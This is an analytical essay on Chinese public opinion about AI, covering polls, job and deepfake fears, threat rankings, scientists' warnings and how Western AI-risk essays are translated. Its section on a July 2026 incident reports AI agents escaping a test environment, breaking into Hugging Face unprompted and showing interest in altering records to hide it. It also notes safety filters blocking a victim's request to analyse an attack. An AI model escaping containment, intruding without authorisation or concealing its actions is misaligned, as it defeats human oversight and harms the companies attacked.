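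Chinese pupils learn that the Qing dynasty closed itself off, missed the industrial revolution and lost wars to European powers and Japan. The lesson they are taught, in a saying adapted from Stalin, is that those who fall behind get beaten. Several essayists trace Chinese attitudes to AI to this lesson. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* begins at Huawei's campus, 19 miles from the beach where the burning of opium in 1839 led to the first Opium War. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* argues that China must not fall behind because property prices are down and its population is ageing.

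This probably explains why the department head in Chengdu connects AI with national strength, but it explains the poll numbers less well. Thailand was never a colony, and its respondents are among the keenest on AI. China and Southeast Asia do share very fast growth within living memory. The New York Times quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops online with delivery drones flying above her flat. Xinhua also cites a society used to rapid change, along with practical benefits and legal safeguards.

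Critical coverage of AI is limited in China. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, according to The New York Times, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. China also has no independent trade unions, which are among AI's loudest critics in the West. Consistent with limited critical coverage, a 2019 study by Cui and Wu found that Chinese people who followed the media more saw more benefits in AI but did not perceive its risks differently (cited in Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, 2024). The link between media use and perceived benefits was weaker among people for whom AI was personally relevant.

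Censorship does not seem to have kept people in China from hearing about AI's harms, since 67% of Chinese respondents told the KPMG–Melbourne researchers that they were concerned about negative outcomes. It may well still make optimism more prominent in public.

In a May 2026 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian argues that much of what looks like enthusiasm for AI in China is fear. She points to the 1990s, when the state closed or restructured its loss-making enterprises under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999, over 24 million workers had lost state jobs. The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. A state job had come with housing, a clinic, a school and a pension, so these workers lost much more than their wages.

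In the same years the Pearl River Delta in the south boomed, and some poor people there became rich overnight. Qian argues that, because officials described the changes as inevitable, people who saw both concluded that nobody could stop them and that those who failed to adapt had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the belief that you catch this one or stay behind for good. For a while that meant learning English, and later it meant learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones and laptops, despite repeated government warnings about its security.

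The OpenClaw queues are Qian's best evidence. People who ignore official warnings are not repeating the official line, and they can't be relying on the government to keep the product safe. But people also queue for products that excite them, and Americans have AI courses and hype too. Her argument would be stronger if a poll showed more fear of missing out in Shenyang than in Shenzhen, or more among the children of workers who lost their jobs. She convincingly explains how a Chinese respondent could agree with Ipsos's statement while feeling mostly anxious, but without such a poll nobody can say how many respondents feel that way.

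Young people are harder to explain this way, since few of them remember the layoffs. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* describes respondents who mostly wanted to know how to make money from generative AI, which fits the "last bus" explanation fairly well. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, begins with differences in the two groups' economic outlooks and job prospects. Job prospects alone are unlikely to explain why young Chinese feel less threatened, since youth unemployment in China is close to 17%.

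### Optimists who worry

High optimism about AI does not imply low fear of it. In the KPMG–Melbourne survey, 69% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and 67% were concerned about negative outcomes. At least 36% must therefore have said both. The true overlap is probably larger, because 36% assumes that everyone who did not see a net benefit was concerned.

Ipsos found that excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia, where nervousness was below 50%, not far under the world average of 52%. A 2022 study by Sindermann and colleagues, as summarised by Brauner and colleagues, found that Chinese participants accepted AI more than German participants did but were no less afraid of it.

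Brauner and colleagues studied only 60 Chinese and 52 German volunteers, too few to represent either country, but they measured how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits, which the big polls don't. Each volunteer rated 15 short scenarios about AI's future for risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers then estimated how strongly the risk and benefit ratings each predicted overall value. Among the Chinese volunteers, risk and benefit counted almost equally (−0.46 and +0.48). Among the Germans, benefit counted about twice as much as risk (+0.72 against −0.34). The Chinese volunteers were more optimistic but, if anything, gave more weight to risk than the Germans did.

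People worry mostly about problems that could affect them directly. In the KPMG–Melbourne survey, 70% of Chinese respondents found it hard to trust online content because AI might have made it, the same as the world average, and 86% wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation. In the same survey, 58% worried about AI manipulating elections, although China has no competitive national elections. They may have had other countries in mind, or the questionnaire may not have suited China.

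Fraud using faked faces has been familiar since 2023, when police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, described a businessman who sent 4.3 million yuan to a swindler after a video call with what looked like his friend. By 2026 the tools were much better. When ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0, the director Jia Zhangke made a short film with it and wrote that he wasn't worried, but Feng Ji, who founded a leading game studio, warned that copyright law faced "unprecedented challenges". ByteDance soon restricted videos of real people. A Chinese feminist group found tutorials for making sexual deepfakes circulating openly on social media, and reporting them to the platforms achieved nothing. In the 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, privacy was the top concern.

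Optimism and fear about AI are most mixed on the subject of jobs. Qian cites a body of survey data in which nearly all Chinese respondents say they accept AI, but 49% believe it will replace jobs. Worldwide, about two in five employees expect AI to replace jobs in their area. Yet Ipsos found Chinese respondents more hopeful than most about AI's effect on the job market. These findings could both be true if people expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, or if they expect the losses to fall on someone else. Bai Guo, who teaches at a business school in Shanghai, told The New York Times that unemployment from AI still felt remote to most people.

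Losing work to AI no longer feels remote to everyone. In 2024 Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan set off a long online argument about drivers' livelihoods. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The company argued that circumstances had changed beyond its control, but arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI. A month later state media reported that the government was preparing a plan to deal with AI's effect on employment.

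## Fear of losing control of AI

Pollsters have asked people in China about a permanent loss of control over AI far less often than about layoffs, fraud and fake videos, which they can already see around them. The best national evidence is a single row in CISS's 2025 threat table.

### Thirteenth of seventeen threats

Respondents rated each threat to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The two AI items were the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, and "uncontrolled" general or super AI becoming a reality.

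| Rank | Threat to China | Average | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US–China strategic competition | 3.60 | 59.7% | 13.0% |
| 2 | International financial or economic crisis | 3.30 | 46.1% | 22.1% |
| 3 | Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 43.8% | 23.6% |
| 4 | Taiwan Strait | 3.23 | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| 5 | False information and manipulation online | 3.21 | 42.0% | 25.7% |
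| 6 | South China Sea disputes | 3.07 | 35.4% | 29.4% |
| **7** | **AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields** | **3.05** | **34.4%** | **29.2%** |
| 8 | Conventional wars | 3.04 | 33.9% | 29.5% |
| 9 | Climate change | 3.01 | 32.1% | 30.6% |
| 10 | Public health crises | 2.99 | 33.9% | 33.5% |
| 11= | China–India border | 2.93 | 30.1% | 33.8% |
| 11= | Transnational organised crime | 2.93 | 32.8% | 36.3% |
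| **13** | **Uncontrolled general or super AI** | **2.86** | **29.5%** | **37.6%** |
| 14 | Korean peninsula | 2.83 | 25.2% | 36.1% |
| 15 | Major energy and food crises | 2.78 | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| 16 | Nuclear war | 2.66 | 24.6% | 45.1% |
| 17 | Terrorism | 2.63 | 23.2% | 45.5% |

The averages leave out people who answered "not sure". For uncontrolled AI, 8.09% chose 5, 21.45% chose 4, 30.98% chose 3, 23.45% chose 2 and 14.18% chose 1. Weighting each score by its share and dividing by the shares' total of 98.15 gives an average of 2.86. CISS codes "not sure" as 0, so including the 4.45% who chose it would lower the average to 2.73 by treating uncertainty as a lack of concern. CISS seems to have inflated the shares by using the wrong denominator, but this error cancels out of the averages.

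A score of 2.86 is just under "medium". Nearly three in ten respondents rated uncontrolled AI a high or very high threat. That is more than gave the same rating to the Korean peninsula, which borders China, or to a major energy and food crisis, but only half the share who gave it to competition with the United States.

The question was about threats to China, and many people probably had rivals and recent news in mind when they answered. Someone could believe that AI might one day end human civilisation and still choose 2 because they think it won't happen soon or would hurt China no more than anyone else. The score doesn't show whether a person who chose "low" thinks superintelligence is impossible, decades away or easy to control.

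Respondents rated the dangers of technology higher when they involved a human enemy. Online manipulation came fifth and AI in weapons-related fields seventh. CISS reports that concern about both had risen notably, but does not mention a similar rise for uncontrolled AI.

### Students who expect smarter machines and fear them little

The students Corvino and Li surveyed in 2024 were younger, better educated and closer to AI research than CISS's respondents. They ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) last among five possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When asked whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17% agreed and 64% disagreed.

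Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, while a third did not. Even if every student who saw AI as a threat to humanity was among the half who expected this, nearly two-thirds of that half saw no such threat or weren't sure. Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely than Peking University students to expect AI to surpass human intelligence.

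Far more of the students supported regulating AI (85%) than supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems (35%), and 43% opposed a pause. In the United States, the polling company YouGov had found 58–61% in favour of a similar pause a year earlier. The students may have had privacy in mind when they asked for regulation, since it topped their list of AI worries. Existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes on that list, but it fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li added up the full rankings. So a minority of the students was quite worried about existential risk, and most of the rest were not.

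Like Chinese respondents, American adults ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. The two publics differ in how many people worry at all. In YouGov's poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

The students put nuclear war above AI and CISS's respondents put AI above nuclear war, but the two results need not conflict. Someone might rate nuclear war a very low threat to China because they think nobody will attack a country that would strike back with nuclear weapons. If asked what could kill everyone on Earth, the same person would very probably name nuclear war first, because they can picture it.

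CISS's own figures fit this reading. Slightly more people gave the top score to nuclear war (8.7%) than to uncontrolled AI (8.1%), but far more also gave nuclear war the bottom score (20.8% against 14.2%), which pulled its average down. Extinction questions draw attention to how bad an event would be, while threat ratings also depend heavily on how likely people think it is. Apart from nuclear war, the two lists agree, with climate change and pandemics above AI on both. Some of the difference could also be a real change of opinion, because the surveys were more than a year apart and DeepSeek's success came in between.

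### Newer surveys

No national poll published by early December 2026 appears to have asked people in China how likely AI is to cause human extinction, whether they want an AI pause, or whether they would support an AI treaty with the United States. Two newer surveys ask similar questions.

In an early 2026 Ipsos survey of about 1,000 people online in each of nine countries, Chinese respondents had the lowest average agreement with four statements about AI's risks (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*). One statement was that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity, and another was that people risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions. The other two concerned unemployment and political parties manipulating voters. On a scale from 1 to 7, China averaged 4.56 across the four statements. Germany was next lowest at 4.91,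 and the United States averaged 5.30.

Even so, China's score of 4.56 is above the midpoint of 4, so the average Chinese respondent leaned towards agreeing that AI is risky. The statement about parties and voters also fits a one-party state badly, which may have lowered the score for reasons unrelated to AI.

The closest question to one about a treaty is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of seven countries, with 2,036 respondents in China. In a conjoint experiment, respondents saw pairs of invented proposals and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal aimed either at people's safety or at innovation, came from either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The experiment combined these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one added to a proposal's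 appeal.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. In China the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), although it was when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped their weights. Chinese respondents were the only national group to prefer national rules to international ones, and they had the strongest preference for government over company rule-making. They also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7, against 5.40 in the United States. That ranking calls for some caution because Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every proposal in the experiment, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how they tend to answer surveys.

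A preference for national rules is weak evidence of how people view a deal with Washington. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and "international level" could mean the United Nations as easily as a US–China agreement. People who trust their own government to regulate AI might well choose the national option without opposing a treaty.

The only other Chinese figures on a pause come from a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group run by the scientist Yi Zeng. Corvino and Li report that 27% of respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading American model, for at least six months. About 6% wanted to pause all research on large models, while 91% agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework. Chinese respondents seem to favor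 oversight of AI much more than stopping it.

### Why catastrophe feels remote

Faith in the state may explain much of this. Silicon Valley fears an AI that nobody can stop, but according to The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could simply "pull the plug", black out the internet and round up whoever was responsible. This faith has some basis, since China's government can and does block services nationwide and tell companies to withdraw products. It also fits the widespread confidence in existing safeguards that the KPMG–Melbourne survey found.

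The belief that officials could shut down a dangerous AI has two serious weaknesses. They can only shut down a system if they notice a problem, and a system that conceals what it is doing may give them no reason to look. They also need control of the computers it runs on. Chinese companies strongly support open-weight models, according to Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, and once someone abroad has downloaded such a model, Beijing cannot shut down that copy. China's leaders don't seem to take control for granted. Early in 2026 Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI must not be allowed to "spiral out of control", The New York Times reported.

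The September article also offers a cultural explanation, that Chinese tradition treats AI as part of nature while Western tradition is full of apocalypses. This is hard to test and easy to overuse. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's tradition, but it scored 5.12 on Jungherr and colleagues' risk index, much closer to the American score than to the mainland's and higher than those of Germany, Italy and Finland. Taiwan also differs from the mainland in its politics, press and military worries, so the comparison can't identify the right explanation, but it counts against tradition as the main one. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, dismisses the idea that China has no conversation about AI risk as "quite silly". Chinese researchers have read the same science fiction as everyone else, and people anywhere tend to get anxious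 when the world changes in ways they can't control.

Other dangers are also more immediate. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's risks that did not mention human extinction. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), he put deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first and cyber threats to personal information second. In a recent example of such a cyber threat, a small California security company had published a simulated AI-assisted breach of WeChat that month. Tencent, which owns the app that Chinese people use for much of daily life, had moved to fix the weakness.

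The public's priorities are not so different from those of the minister of state security, who can be expected to focus on national security. CISS's respondents also put online manipulation well above uncontrolled AI. For older people in the north-east, who remember the layoffs that Zilan Qian describes in Asterisk, mass job loss is also a more familiar fear than losing control of AI.

Silence about AI catastrophe is probably mostly due to indifference, but fear of reprisals may help explain silence about other dangers of AI. State media attacked Lao Dongyan, a law professor who had criticised surveillance technology, according to Lawfare, which argues that reprisals like this have made such criticism rare. In 2023 police in Shanghai questioned a man who had come to a Halloween parade dressed as a surveillance camera. Nobody is known to have got into similar trouble for predicting that superintelligence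 will wipe out humanity, and state media even report such predictions. On 10 September 2026, Global Times told Chinese readers that three researchers at the American company Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

Readers of that report could take it as a warning about AI or as news about Americans. A September article by the reporter Liza Lin, *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (roughly, "China has no time for AI panic"), supports the second reading. Lin (2026) writes that China has responded to the alarm in Silicon Valley with a shrug, and that people in China regard the fear of losing control as a purely American problem.

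### Chinese scientists who warn in public

Several of China's best-known computer scientists have warned about losing control of AI. In July 2023 Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. He had already signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, and the May 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these statements. MIRI, an American research institute,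 wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence and so has a motive to find Chinese allies, but anyone can check the quotations.

Most of the statements that Logogram examines are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches given in China and not promoted abroad. They do not fit the suspicion, sometimes held by foreign sceptics, that such warnings are meant for foreign audiences, though Zeng's UN speech would. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, wrote as early as 2015 that there was no fundamental obstacle to a machine "superbrain", and that he did not know whether people would meet angels or devils. He later signed the pause letter too. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in 2022 that experts had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but that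 they had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, which gives him some reason to stress the danger.

Some of their warnings are less serious than others. Logogram suspects that some experts talk about AI safety partly to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, and it finds parts of a 2021 paper Huang co-wrote on the risks of general AI close to incoherent. Huang has since shifted his position, arguing that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp and that the right answer is a stronger shield.

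The Chinese government has favoured these scientists more than it has agreed with them. For years it was unclear whether anyone in government was listening. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when Chinese leaders called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, the context suggested that they meant national security and China's own control of the technology. Carnegie dates the first hint of a change to an ethics document that a science ministry committee issued in September 2021. By 2025 Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government, were leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call it a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial domestic challenges.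 Zeng and Xue still speak fairly freely. *MAD problem* reports that at an event in the US Capitol in April 2026 they called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development.

Their colleagues have mostly continued to develop AI. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does much of China's best testing of models for dangerous abilities. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, although Huang has said society should invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development.

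These experts have not persuaded much of the public either. Yao and Xue teach at Tsinghua and Huang at Peking University, and students at those two universities ranked AI last among the causes of extinction. Zeng signed the call for a pause, and his own research centre found that roughly a quarter of its Chinese respondents supported one. These figures don't show how many people had heard of the warnings. Logogram believes that, for laypeople with a moderate interest in AI, these experts are among the most prominent Chinese voices on the subject, so lack of awareness is unlikely to fully explain the ranking by students at elite universities.

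### The Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 gave the warnings some support. OpenAI announced on 21 July that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. Nobody had told them to. METR and Redwood Research, two American groups that study AI safety, published an independent investigation on 26 August. They and OpenAI both released Chinese translations of their reports. About 1,200 agents took part in the test. None alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed an interest in altering their own records to hide what they had done.

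According to ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, state-led channels on Weibo promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". Millions of users may therefore have seen "lost control" applied to a real event, but in connection with an American company. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing ordered this line, since Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience.

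The Chinese model was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June. Hugging Face had first asked leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", and the security think tank Anquan Neican concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence.

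GLM-5.2's role is less clear. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Sherman (2026) wrote in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face had used the model to detect and respond to the breach. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that it had helped the company contain the attack very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence in real time, and ChinaTalk concludes that GLM-5.2 mostly helped to work out afterwards what had happened. Even if the model did help contain the attack, Hugging Face chose it because it would accept the data and could run locally. Those are good reasons to use open models, but little evidence of whether Chinese ones are more capable or safer.

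Specialist coverage was more sober. On 29 August Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, published a long report that drew on the investigations. It stressed that no human had directed the agents to attack, and treated stopping many agents from amplifying each other's risks as a problem that AI safety research could no longer avoid. The report proposed no policy, but ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state-directed paper gave such prominence to a story with little connection to China. In another article, the paper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who recommended using AI to fight AI and treating every agent as a possible insider threat.

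Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, posted two commentaries in July expressing alarm at the persistence of AI agents. He argued that the patriotic conclusion, that domestic models beat American ones, was not the only lesson for China. A human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, he argued, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once. He wanted hard limits on agents' running time, permissions and network access, and a circuit breaker that trips as soon as something abnormal happens. He also wanted companies to keep models that they can run and control themselves. Zhou sells security software, so his recommendations suit his business, but the commentaries do not read like a bid for easy approval on Weibo.

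Zhou's circuit breaker is a version of pulling the plug, but he wants engineers to install it beforehand instead of counting on the police to arrive afterwards. He and Huang Wenhong both treated the incident as a cybersecurity problem with engineering solutions. Zeng or Yao might have read it as a step towards a permanent loss of human control, but neither Zhou nor Huang presented it that way.

No published poll compares Chinese opinion before and after July, so the effect on the wider public can only be judged from impressions. In August, according to Business Report's summary of New York Times reporting, a series of AI hacking incidents had raised anxiety in the United States, while China continued to treat AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. Lin described Chinese indifference a month later. By then, a channel linked to CCTV had shifted its attention from OpenAI's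 agents to the motives of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

The incident was a rather weak test of whether accidents change minds, because an American company's system attacked another American company, nobody in China was harmed, and the story had a Chinese hero. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argues that Beijing will take meaningful action only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, and compares this to Chinese climate policy a decade ago. Public fear may follow a similar path. If so, a much smaller accident in a Chinese hospital or power station would raise it more than 1,200 rogue agents in California.

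## How Western writing on AI risk is read in China

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. A day later AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, published an excited but faithful summary. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant" and relayed his warning that AI hangs over humanity like the sword of Damocles. Amodei is one of the most vocal American supporters of chip export controls, and his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

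*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) is the fullest study of how Chinese writers handle such essays. Calvin Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who learned written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong. He did the study during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

### Sixty-one sources on four essays

Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources, including news articles, WeChat posts and Zhihu threads, that discussed four Western essays. All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years, and US–China competition is a central theme of each.

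| Essay | Written by | Argument | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (2024) | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | The US should stay ahead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" (2025) | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and colleagues | A scenario in which the two countries race to superintelligence | over 20 |
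| "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) | Dario Amodei | The main risks of "powerful AI" and how to defend against them | over 20 |

For each source, Duff recorded whether the writer took a position on the essay and whether they mentioned US–China competition. In 85% of sources the writer took no position, which he calls a neutral framing. Only 43% mentioned the competition, usually in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for "The Adolescence of Technology". That leaves about ten of the nineteen sources on the other two essays that mentioned it, so roughly half the people who wrote about an American plan to beat China, or about deterrence between the two countries, did not mention the competition.

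His article gives no search terms and no coding rules beyond the definition of "neutral", so another researcher couldn't repeat the count exactly. He could also count only what platforms had left online.

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that total readership was over a million for "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. China has about 1.1 billion internet users, so a million readers would be fewer than one in a thousand. The number of individual readers is probably lower still, since people who read one summary of "AI 2027" may well have read others.

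An audience of that size can't have much effect on a national poll, but it could matter inside an AI company or a ministry because the readers are not a random sample of the public. The best summaries appeared on specialist WeChat accounts such as AI Era and Synced (机器之心), and the busiest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads on "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views and threads on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000.

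Some of these readers had little interest in AI risk. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made a lot of money. Duff takes the greater attention to the two later essays as a sign that powerful AI is becoming more salient in China. That may be right, but "AI 2027" would attract readers anyway because it is a gripping story, and Amodei's essay would because he runs one of the world's most famous AI companies.

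### What the Chinese versions leave out

Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news service, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay. It left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat but kept his general argument about authoritarian governments misusing AI. A headhunting firm that translated the same essay changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Era's summary of "AI 2027" included a timeline that went from automated programming in early 2026 to the first job losses late that year. The timeline omitted the events in between, when China recognizes the race and its government concentrates the country's AI research around one company.

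These changes could reverse an argument's meaning. If Ms Lin, the invented pharmacist, read that "large state entities" might use AI to seize power, she would probably think of the United States, because it has the most advanced AI.

No official instruction to cut such passages has come to light, and an order from the censors would probably have produced more uniform cuts. The original essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese writers discussed the race openly. Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of the cuts.

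He also thinks that readers of technology news care more about what AI can do than about geopolitics. This could explain why so few people wrote about "Superintelligence Strategy", and why short summaries skip the rivalry. It can't explain why someone would translate all but one paragraph of an essay, or replace "CCP" with a longer and vaguer phrase. Caution is the obvious reason for both. Standing rules already restrict what commercial outlets may publish about the government, so editors don't need a new order to be cautious, and self-censorship is hard to distinguish from instruction.

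Chinese writers sometimes admit to this caution. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post suggesting that AI might lead to communism, in which everyone's standard of living would rise greatly. Although he was describing communism favourably, he broke off and told readers he was worried that the post wouldn't get past the censors otherwise, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

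When outlets copy one another, one person's caution spreads to many articles. AI Era's doctored timeline also ran on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and on The Paper, a state media outlet. Several early Chinese pieces called "AI 2027" a 76-page report, although it has 71 pages, which suggests that their writers were working from one another's articles.

### Censorship as a clue to official thinking

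An earlier analysis, posted online in April 2025, identified the page-count error. It examined nine Chinese items that appeared within days of "AI 2027". Going by its descriptions, five of the nine mentioned the US–China rivalry, close to the 60% that Duff found in a larger set a year later.

The frankest writers tended to have few readers or some form of cover. A programmer's post labelled the report science fiction but kept the theft of American models, Taiwan and both endings. It had 24 views two weeks later. A personal blog discussed the race at length but called China "East Big" (东大). A Tencent News columnist dropped the geopolitics except for one line in the timeline, "China fully awakens", and joked that China had surely woken up already.

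Some gaps may have nothing to do with politics. A Bilibili account posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two "AI 2027" authors. The analysis treats the missing sections on China and misaligned AI as a sign of editorial preference. But the uploader may have just stopped there, since the first missing section was about whether superintelligence could transform science, an unlikely topic to censor.

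The analysis also proposed using censorship to infer what China's leaders think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the leaders came to see a race to AGI as a matter of national security, censors would probably block foreign forecasts more consistently and allow a narrower range of opinion at home, and an official line would appear. "AI 2027" circulated fairly freely in April 2025, so the leaders may not yet have taken that view.

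Later events suggest that open access to the four essays is a weak signal of how seriously Beijing takes the danger of losing control of AI. In September 2025 bodies under China's internet regulator published a new version of the country's AI safety framework, which put human control at the top of its list of principles for trustworthy AI. Early in 2026 Xi Jinping warned senior officials about AI spiralling out of control. Yet in May 2026 Duff found that the essays were still accessible and that there was no coherent state-led narrative. Official concern had grown without any obvious change in the treatment of foreign forecasts. This doesn't refute the proposal, because leaders can worry about losing control of AI without believing that they are in a race to AGI.

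In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published something like an official line, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Reading *Qiushi* directly is an easier way to learn the journal's position than inferring it from what bloggers leave out.

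Censors also have good reason to ignore foreign forecasts, whatever the leaders believe, because a scenario about 2027 with a modest readership is unlikely to cause protests. The 2025 analysis includes this caveat. The headhunting firm's choice of words is evidence of what the firm feared. A record of which posts platforms delete, and when, would be a better signal.

### What "neutral" coverage shows

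Duff describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", but his figure of 85% supports "serious" better than "sympathetic". AI Era ran a headline on "AI 2027" saying that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into NPCs, the background characters in video games. The article ended with experts who thought the forecast unscientific. A piece like that would count as neutral under Duff's definition, even though the writer tries to frighten readers and then reassures them, because the label means only that the writer didn't say whether he agreed.

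About nine of the 61 sources took a position, but Duff doesn't report how many agreed with the essay. He quotes one worried Zhihu user, who compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

The Zhihu thread that the 2025 analysis examined is a better guide to opinion, because people go there to argue. It had drawn about 155,000 views and at least 36 replies by mid-April 2025, and the commenters seem to have read the English report, including its passages on China. Many objected to its portrayal of China as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by his figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants. Two dismissed the forecast as semi-science fiction, and some suspected that it was meant to influence policy in Washington. Others argued about how hard such systems would be to control and whether progress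 could be that fast. One took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well.

These readers resented the report's view of their country but still discussed its technical claims. They were a few dozen people on one site, but their comments suggest that the passages on China reduce readers' trust in the writer more than their interest in the argument.

Amodei's case shows how much trust can be lost. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang spoke with a Chinese man who reads research papers and works closely with AI researchers. She told him that Amodei supports export controls because he believes democracies must lead in a technology this powerful. The man was baffled that Amodei's central political belief could be so simple. He asked whether there was really nothing more to it, even though Chinese accounts had summarised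 the essay for a large audience half a year earlier.

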